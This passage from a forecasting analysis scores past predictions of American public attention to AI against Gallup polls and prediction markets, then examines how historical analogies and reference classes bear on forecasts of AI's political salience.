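Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Of the 111 valid ranges for the Gallup question, 73% contained the actual result, so these forecasters were only slightly overconfident. The result was close to zero, though, so any range that started low enough would have included it.

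### Right about benchmarks, wrong about revenue and attention

The same people did much better on AI's test scores:

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard math problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
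| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI thinks the forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The survey gave an outdated starting figure for revenue, which was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

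The survey's median forecasts implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold and public attention four- to fivefold. Attention instead grew more slowly than revenue, rising by 40% to 65% depending on which months of 2024 serve as the baseline. This also counts against McGuire's argument that rapid progress will soon make AI a leading political issue, because the forecasters predicted progress fairly well but still overestimated attention.

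Some forecasters who expected very fast progress did not make this mistake. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the project's staff did particularly well on public salience relative to other respondents. It names Jonas Vollmer (10th of 413 overall), Thomas Larsen (16th) and Daniel Kokotajlo (41st). These are only the staff who agreed to be named alongside their forecasts, so the group's average may have been lower. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third overall but wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had somewhat overestimated salience.

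### Would "no change" have won?

A no-change forecast assumes the latest value will continue. Forecasters in many fields use it as a minimum standard, because a method that can't beat it adds nothing. The table compares it with the survey and with forecasts of the same question on two platforms. The Metaculus question *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most* collected one set of estimates, and a student AI safety group at Harvard made a forecast on Metaculus with ten people.

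| Forecast | Value | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change from March–December 2024 | 0.45% | 0.18 too low |
| No change from September–December 2024 | 0.38% | 0.25 too low |
| Manifold, December 2024 | About 1.1% | 0.5 too high |
| Metaculus, last estimate | 1.15% | 0.5 too high |
| Harvard group, February 2025 | 1.24% | 0.6 too high |
| AI Digest survey, median | 2% | 1.4 too high |

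The Manifold figure is the midpoint of the odds traders gave to seven ranges. They gave an 18% chance to the correct range, 0.51% to 1%, and the same chance to results above 5%.

No change was the best forecast in the table, and its error was less than a fifth of the survey's.

### What rounding does to the scores

Gallup publishes whole percentages and prints an asterisk for results above zero but below 0.5%. It reported an asterisk for October and November 2025 and 1% for December (Gallup (2026)). The official result of 0.625% matches the September–December average if September also had an asterisk and the scorers counted each asterisk as 0.5%.

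An asterisk can stand for much less than 0.5%. When Gallup interviewed 1,200 people in July 2026, six or fewer named each issue marked with an asterisk, and about three named technology (Gallup). Even ignoring sampling error, rounding means the true average for late 2025 could be anywhere from 0.13% to 0.75%. Across that range, the survey's 2% was too high, and a forecast of no change was more accurate than both Metaculus forecasts.

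The scoring rule also biases the average upward. If each asterisk counts as 0.5%, a steady true share of 0.4%, which fits Gallup's recent polls, would give an average of about 0.69%. The apparent rise in 2025 could therefore come entirely from rounding and chance. In September 2024 nobody in Gallup's sample named technology (Gallup (2024)). If one person had, the baseline for the last four months of that year would probably have been 0.5% instead of 0.38%.

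Rounding causes bigger problems for yes-or-no forecasts. Manifold had three markets on whether Gallup's technology figure would reach 1%, 2% or 5% before the end of 2025:

| Threshold | Odds in September | Odds in mid-December | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 22% | Yes, in December's poll |
| 2% | 44% | 12% | No |
| 5% | 21% | 11% | No |

The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. The average is 0.15 for September's odds and 0.21 for December's. By December, traders had become more realistic about the two higher thresholds, but they scored worse because one poll rounded up to 1%.

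A forecaster who assumed a steady 0.4% would have given a 75% chance that at least one of the last three polls of the year would show 1%, and almost no chance of reaching the other thresholds. That forecast scores 0.02. It relies on hindsight, since the 0.4% comes mostly from later polls, but it shows that a good no-change forecast has to allow for noise.

### How much one year can show

The 317 people who answered the Gallup question all forecast the same number, so their results amount to one test of the group. A surge of attention late in 2025 would have made most of them look too cautious.

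The survey's result is better evidence against a steady rise than against a sudden jump. Attention did not grow a little every month in 2025, but a forecast that gave a small chance of a disaster pushing AI past 10% could still have been right, because unlikely events usually don't happen.

In December 2024, Manifold traders gave an 8% chance of a result above 10%. The ten past issues used as base rates suggest about 3.4% a year. The chance of a year without such a result is 96.6% under the lower figure and 92% under the higher one, so each such year favors the lower figure by a factor of only 1.05. It would take about 14 of these years in a row to favor it by two to one.

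A forecast of no change is therefore hard to beat in most years, but it predicts poorly when an issue will take off. Made in February 2020, it would have missed COVID-19's rise to 45% of American answers two months later. Forecasters who want to predict a threshold crossing should give the probability of a jump separately from their best guess for an ordinary year.

### The Metaculus forecast for January 2028

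Metaculus asks the same question about January 2028. Its estimate was 19.3% in August 2025 (Metaculus) and 11.7% in July 2026 (Metaculus), the latest figure available. The page listed 136 forecasters in August 2025 and 96 in July 2026, so some of the fall may reflect a change in who was forecasting.

The reasons listed for a lower figure in 2026 were that the public is focused on the economy, immigration and government, technology was still under 0.5% after three years of AI news, and even the biggest issues score low on this question. All three were already true in 2025.

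The passage of time may explain the fall better. If forecasters think a surge is equally likely in any month, their estimate should shrink as the deadline approaches. There were 29 months left in August 2025 and 18 in July 2026. Scaling 19.3% down in proportion gives 12%, almost exactly the new estimate. So the forecasters may not have changed their minds about how likely a surge is in any given month.

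Even 11.7% is a high forecast. In Gallup's September 2026 poll, it would have put AI third, behind the government and inflation and ahead of the economy in general and immigration. If the estimate is a median, forecasters think AI is more likely than not to be above 10% in the forecast month. Assuming a constant yearly rate, the base rates suggest only a 6% to 7% chance that it will cross 10% at any time by the end of 2028. Forecasters may have good reasons to think AI is different, but their record for 2025 doesn't make this forecast more credible.

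### Markets on the 2028 election

Manifold users bet play money on several versions of the question of whether AI will be a major issue in 2028. The versions resolve in different ways:

| Question about 2028 | Odds | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI at least as big a political issue as abortion? | 80% in December 2025, 83% in March 2026 | The creator's judgment |
| Same, by funding | 83% in April 2026 | Money |
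| Does AI rank at least as high as abortion in Gallup's open question? | 51% in December 2024, 75% in April 2026, 60% in May 2026 | Gallup's poll |
| Is AI a top-five issue for voters? | 66% in February 2026 | Share rating it extremely or very important, in a Gallup poll |
| Is AI a top-three issue for voters? | 50% in December 2025, 52% in April 2026 | The title names no survey |

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue*, says he will resolve the first market using a combination of how much people discuss each issue in elections, how much money goes to interest groups, and how much of the political conversation each takes up. Traders are therefore partly betting on how he will judge the evidence. In 2023 he gave AI a 20% chance of being at least as big an issue as abortion. In December 2025 he wrote that, if a survey he had linked to should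 be taken seriously, AI had already passed abortion and his prediction had failed.

A commenter on the market objected that only about 1% of people would name AI without being given a list, compared with perhaps 10% for abortion. The estimate for AI was right, but Gallup's figure for abortion that month was also 1%.

The Gallup version is thus easy to win without AI becoming salient. From January to September 2026, technology matched or beat abortion in four of nine polls, and in all four both were at 1% or less. Rounding can also hide a real gap. In July, for example, 18 people named abortion and about three named technology.

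Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important* depends on a rating question and cites Gallup's 2022 list of voters' issues as an example. To place in the top five, AI would have to be on Gallup's list and then overtake issues that nearly everyone calls important. In October's AP-NORC poll, it came last of the five issues reported. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja offered to bet on AI reaching the top five at 45%, well below the Manifold price, and on AI matching abortion at 85%.

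One political market, Manifold's *8. AI a central issue in the 2026 U.S. midterms*, is already past its date. It stood at 63% in April 2026 and 49% in May. The underlying prediction was that jobs would become the biggest AI issue of the year. Cygnal's post-election figure of 1% suggests the answer is no, but campaign spending or ballot fights over data centers could support a yes.

### Forecasts still waiting for a result

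Cotra's median forecast for Gallup's December 2026 poll is 2%, with a 20% chance of 1% or less and a 20% chance of 7% or more (Planned Obsolescence). The September reading of 1% is at the bottom of that range. She calls the measure awkward and would rather track AI's median rank among issues, but knows of no regular poll that measures it.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey for 2026, which closed on January 25. Its question about public opinion uses a YouGov poll on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, according to the Manifold market *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*. The previous result was 11 points in favor of the drawbacks, and the market's odds in April 2026 implied about 14. The poll measures opinion of AI rather than its salience.

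Expert forecasters could provide a useful check on AI enthusiasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares experts with "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its first three rounds covered AI progress, scientific discovery and the adoption of AI, so they can't be compared directly with the Gallup forecasts.

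All the scored forecasts and the markets on 2028 concern the United States, so they provide no evidence about whether anyone can predict where AI will become salient first. Someone could set up a British version of the question now, using Ipsos' category for AI and technology.

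## How far the historical analogies can be trusted

The scored forecasts of AI's salience cover one quiet year in one country, so they can't show whether nuclear power, ozone, climate change and pandemics are useful analogies. Researchers have tested forecasting by analogy in other fields, mostly on conflicts and business decisions, and found some support for it. They also found that the choice of cases can easily determine the forecast.

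### Tests of forecasting by analogy

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people would make in eight conflicts. Some experts relied on their own judgment. Others listed similar past situations, rated how closely each resembled the conflict, and matched each situation's outcome to one of the possible decisions. The forecast was the decision matched to the situation the expert had rated most similar.

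The table also gives the score that guessing would produce and the score for role-play, in which volunteers act out the conflict and the forecaster notes what they decide. Both figures come from Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
| Experts using their own judgment | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
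| Same, if they had two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |
| Role-play | 62% |

The samples were small. In an earlier version of the comparison, in Green's 2003 thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, about 45% of the 60 individual forecasts from analogies were right, compared with about 33% of the 96 from unaided judgment. The standard error of that 12-point gap is about 8 points, even before allowing for the forecasts all concerning the same eight conflicts. The evidence that analogies beat guessing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they beat an expert's own judgment.

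*Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a release from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, describes a study of experts' unaided judgment in which more confident forecasts were not more accurate. Of the 68 high-confidence forecasts, 28% were right, compared with 41% of the 35 low-confidence ones.

Using many cases seems to work better than using a few familiar ones. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found this in a study of private-equity investment decisions. The paper also forecast film revenues by combining a broad reference class with judgments of how similar each case was to the film in question, and these forecasts were more accurate than those from regression models.

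McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise at a private-equity company. The group's median forecast for one of its investments was a return of about 50%. After filling out a table of comparable investments, its members saw that this was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The article also reports that the head of a major film studio said he typically used one past film to forecast a new one's revenue, and had never used more than two.

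Forecasters of AI's salience have four past issues to compare it with, which is closer to the studio head's practice than to a proper reference class. They are also predicting timing over a period of years, whereas Green and Armstrong's experts chose among a few possible decisions. Success at choosing among decisions is only modest evidence of success at predicting timing.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

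Green and Armstrong later applied their method to climate change in *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011), an unpublished manuscript. They kept 26 of 71 proposed analogies. To qualify, an alarm had to rest on forecasts of catastrophe from human effects on the physical environment, have the support of experts, politicians and the media, and come with calls for strong action. They judged that none of the 26 forecasts had been accurate and that government action had done harm in 20 of the 23 cases where governments acted. They predicted that the alarm over warming would also end in harm.

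The statistician Andrew Gelman checked the two cases he knew about. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he pointed out that the warning about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes, had been coded as wrong in direction, as if radon prevented cancer. Most experts think it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. He also doubted that a limited risk like radon belonged in the same class as climate change, though he thought forecasters might still learn something from smaller risks if they modeled the difference in scale.

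Green and Armstrong had a written procedure and fixed criteria, but their result still depended on which alarms they included and how they scored them. The ten country-issue pairs used earlier have the same weakness, because a single forecaster chose the starting dates and had to assume two of the outcomes.

People under pressure usually choose analogies with much less care. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews and declassified documents to study the American decision to fight in Vietnam. He argues that leaders use historical analogies to work out what is at stake and what to do, as well as to justify decisions they have already made. The three that mattered most were the Korean War, the 1938 Munich agreement that appeased Hitler, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, which would have suggested staying out. President Lyndon Johnson wrote in a note to himself, "To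 give in = another Munich." Khong (2021) recounts in *Beware of Munich* that Johnson's old friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him Vietnam was nothing of the kind.

In 2023 experts compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that nuclear winter is a better analogy, because AI's harms are more likely to spread through society in complicated ways than to arrive all at once. Forecasters should expect a sudden jump in attention if the nuclear war analogy is right, and a pattern more like that of climate change if the nuclear winter analogy is.

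Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* finds several similarities between the AI safety and climate debates, including fear of a point of no return, people who expect an apocalypse, and companies that put profit first. These are features of how specialists argue, and they could all be present while the public paid no attention.

### No single correct reference class

Choosing cases carefully doesn't fully solve the problem, because one event always belongs to many classes. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave the example of a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, whose chance of living to 61 depends on whether we class him with Englishmen or with people who have tuberculosis. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that every major account of probability runs into this difficulty. In his view, a probability is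 always relative to some class or condition, so an event has no definite probability until we name one. That still leaves the practical question of which class should guide a decision.

The estimate depends heavily on which of the ten pairs are used. Assuming a constant yearly rate, all ten together give AI in the United States about a 7% chance of reaching 10% within two years, while the American pairs alone give about 1%. The German pairs alone give AI in Germany a 16% chance. Each of these choices of pairs is reasonable.

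*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that choosing a reference class is less of a problem for people who make many predictions at once, because statistical tools can keep the problem small overall. Those tools can't determine the right class for an individual case. They can help an insurer with a million customers, but a forecaster asking when Americans will worry about AI is predicting a single case.

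### Issues that never took off

The four issues are in the reference class because they became famous. The ten pairs include cases where an issue failed to reach 10% in a country, but they include no warning that the public ignored everywhere. Such warnings are probably much more common than famous ones.

Here are some candidates, with a starting date for each:

- **Asteroid impact, 1992.** A NASA report proposed a search for asteroids that could hit the earth. In 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured well over a thousand people, which gave the issue a dramatic event of its own.
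- **Antibiotic resistance, 1998.** A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that the country could return to the days before antibiotics. Drug-resistant infections already killed many people each year, so the lack of attention wasn't due to a lack of harm.
- **Nanotechnology, 2000.** The computer scientist Bill Joy warned in Wired magazine that self-replicating machines could destroy the living world. The same essay covered intelligent robots.

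If none of these ever reached 10% in the United States, Britain or Germany, a fairly safe assumption, they add nine pairs and 264 years of observation without a crossing. The next table also shows the results without the pandemic pairs, since one virus produced three of the seven crossings.

| Cases included | Crossings | Years observed | Chance within two years | Crossed within 15 years (Kaplan–Meier) |
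|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten original pairs | 7 | 208 | 7% | 76% |
| Ten pairs plus nine failures | 7 | 472 | 3% | 38% |
| Original pairs without pandemics | 4 | 163 | 5% | 57% |
| Without pandemics, plus nine failures | 4 | 427 | 2% | 25% |

Adding three forgotten issues cuts the estimate by more than half. Counting antibiotic resistance from 1945, when Alexander Fleming warned about it in his Nobel lecture, would cut it further. A list of every serious expert warning since the Second World War might include dozens of issues, and the two-year chance would then be close to zero.

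The main reply is that AI has already gone further politically than most of these issues did. About a third of American adults call it one of the most important issues for their vote, and it has produced ballot fights and expensive lobbying. Nanotechnology had nothing comparable. A fairer comparison would include only issues that had got this far, but nobody has compiled such a list. Leaving out issues that did take off, such as nuclear weapons in 1980s Britain, also makes takeoff look rarer than it is.

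Averaging across classes is sensible when we don't know which one is right. Green and colleagues cite a review of 30 studies in which combining forecasts reduced error by 12% on average. The four two-year figures in the table average about 4%. Combining them would probably reduce error by less than it did in those studies, because combining works best when the forecasts draw on different information, and these four share most of their rows.

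### Countries that react to the same events

The seven crossings come from about four episodes: the Swedish election of 1976, Chernobyl, the environmental wave of 1989–90 and COVID-19. Most of the crossings are therefore not independent.

This difficulty, known as Galton's problem, is common in comparisons between countries, and *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) calls it a centuries-old challenge. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) explain that nations influence their neighbors and share cultural ancestors, so treating each as a separate case produces too many false positives. In a later reply to critics, they add that most studies of national values and economies don't try to correct for this, and that most of the corrections in use achieve little. Their critics object to making such corrections the default.

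Dependence among the seven crossings widens the range around the base rate for AI. If they were independent, a 95% range for the two-year chance would be about 3% to 13%. With four independent episodes, it is about 2% to 16%.

Forecasts that cover several countries depend on how likely those countries are to cross the threshold for political salience together. Suppose the United States, Britain and Germany each have a 7% chance of crossing. If the countries are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is 20%, and the chance that all three do is about 0.03%. If they could cross only because of a shared event that moved all three, both chances are 7%. The history of reactor accidents and COVID-19 suggests that the real chances lie between these two cases. A forecaster who publishes a separate number for each country should also say how likely the countries are to cross together.

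The ten pairs also come from only four countries, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden. Japan, which had the worst reactor accident since Chernobyl, is missing because no comparable polling series was available. The pairs don't support an estimate for India, Brazil or South Korea, where the rate could easily be different.

### How AI differs from the four cases

| | Nuclear power | Ozone | Climate change | Pandemics | AI in late 2026 |
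|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Rare, dramatic accidents | None people could see | Extreme weather | Deaths within weeks | Few identifiable victims |
| Culprit | Plant operators and governments | A few chemical companies | Nearly everyone | A virus, then governments | A few well-known companies |
| Personal use | Electricity, which has other sources | Spray cans, easy to replace | Cars, heating, flights | None | Wide and growing |
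| Speed of change | Decades | Decades | Decades | Weeks | Months |
| Industry power | Strong, often state-backed | Weakened once substitutes appeared | Very strong | Little resistance at first | Strong |
| Expert agreement | Split | Cause unsettled until 1988 | Broad | Broad once the virus spread | Split on the gravest risks |

The lack of visible harm lowers the forecast for AI, probably more than any other difference from the historical cases. Four of the seven crossings followed an event that killed people. The other three didn't, so harm isn't strictly necessary, but an election campaign or a wave of environmental news helped those issues. AI's harms may also become visible on a small scale, as they did with the suicides of young chatbot users.

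AI risk has a clear culprit, which should raise the forecast, especially compared with climate change. Voters can name the companies that build AI, and many already distrust them. But a well-known company was also behind the Hugging Face break-in, and Gallup's figure hardly moved. When criminals misuse AI, people may blame the criminals rather than the companies.

Personal use of AI could either weaken or strengthen public support for limits on it. Nearly half of likely American voters use AI at least sometimes, and people who like a product may resist limits on it, as drivers do. But users would also notice quickly if AI harmed them. Americans gave up many of their spray cans within a year because other products did the same job. If people see a safer chatbot as an easy replacement for a dangerous one, their use of AI may be less of an obstacle to limits than their use of cars.

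AI is changing faster than reactors or the climate did, which should raise the forecast if incidents become more frequent as capability grows. The earlier estimate assumed 0.2 large incidents a year and gave the United States a 9% chance of crossing by the end of 2028. If the rate doubled in the second year, the chance would be 13%. But the scored forecasts for 2025 showed that attention doesn't automatically keep pace with technology.

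A powerful industry makes laws less likely but may make the issue more salient. Open conflict over emissions targets seems to have made climate change more salient in carbon-dependent countries, and AI companies may do the same for AI risk if they fight regulation openly. So far, many of their campaign ads have avoided the subject.

Expert disagreement probably matters less than people in the field assume. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol without agreement on the cause of the ozone hole. Dahlgren thinks the most striking difference between AI and climate change is that AI's effects seem less well understood. That could lower the forecast by making it harder for reporters to connect an event with AI, much as German newspapers were slow to link heatwaves to climate change. But investigators established the cause of the Hugging Face break-in within weeks.

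Adding up these effects would give false precision, because with six features and only four past issues, a forecaster can find weights that fit all four issues perfectly but don't help predict the next one.

### Forecasting each case from the other three

A simple check is to leave out one issue, calculate the Kaplan–Meier estimate from the pairs for the other three, and see how well it predicts the share of countries in which the omitted issue reaches 10% within 15 years of the first warning. For ozone the period is 13 years, because observation ended then.

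| Issue left out | Forecast from the other three | What happened | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 82% | 67% (2 of 3) | 15 too high |
| Ozone | 44% | 0% (0 of 1) | 44 too high |
| Climate change | 82% | 67% (2 of 3) | 15 too high |
| Pandemics | 57% | 100% (3 of 3) | 43 too low |

The average error is about 30 points. Always answering 50% would have given an average error of 33 points, so the other three issues barely helped.

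The method looks better at predicting dates. It predicts a median lag of 15 years for both nuclear power and climate change, where the actual medians were 9 and 11. For pandemics it predicts 11 years, and the three countries took 15. The errors are therefore four to six years, but they depend on starting dates that a forecaster chose after knowing the outcomes. If the pandemic lag were counted from 1997, when bird flu first killed people in Hong Kong, instead of from 2005, it would be 23 years and the error would be 12.

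This check also can't detect the bias toward famous issues, because every issue it leaves out is famous too. The three forgotten issues are a harder test. Based on the ten original pairs, each had a 76% chance of reaching 10% in a given country within 15 years. If the assumption about them is right, none did so anywhere, an error of 76 points. The two-year estimate stays between 5% and 8% when any one of the four famous issues is left out, but it falls to 3% when the three forgotten issues are added.

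### Whether people would call the problem AI

Pollsters counted most of the past issues under a broader category, as the Politbarometer did with nuclear power. Antibiotic resistance came up in Britain's 2005 election, when the Conservatives campaigned on hospital infections, but a voter who cared about that would probably have told Ipsos that the problem was the health service.

When asked about the country's main problem, people may name either the cause of their troubles or the result. In April 2020, when American unemployment was close to 15%, more than three times as many Americans named COVID-19 as named an economic problem. During the 2008 financial crisis, most named the economy, although banks had done much to cause the crisis. This may be because everyone could identify the virus as a single cause, while the causes of the financial crisis were complicated and hard to see.

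If that pattern holds, the type of harm will decide whether people see it as an AI issue. They would probably call a major incident caused by AI agents an AI problem, but they would see gradual layoffs as a jobs issue, higher electricity bills as a price issue, and harm to children perhaps as a social media or parenting issue. This suggests that Leicht's view that AI will surface inside larger issues is right for only some harms.

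The size of the undercount could decide whether a forecast comes true. Suppose AI is behind the main worry of 12% of Americans, with 5% naming AI itself, 4% jobs, 2% prices and 1% children's safety. Gallup's technology category would show 5%, so a forecast that it would cross 10% would fail. Politicians would still feel pressure, mostly to protect jobs and lower bills, and they might do nothing about loss of control.

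When someone names jobs or prices, the interviewer could ask a follow-up question about what is causing the problem and record whether the person mentions AI without prompting. Pollsters would need to start before any surge, because without an earlier reading they couldn't tell whether people had begun to blame AI or had been blaming it all along.
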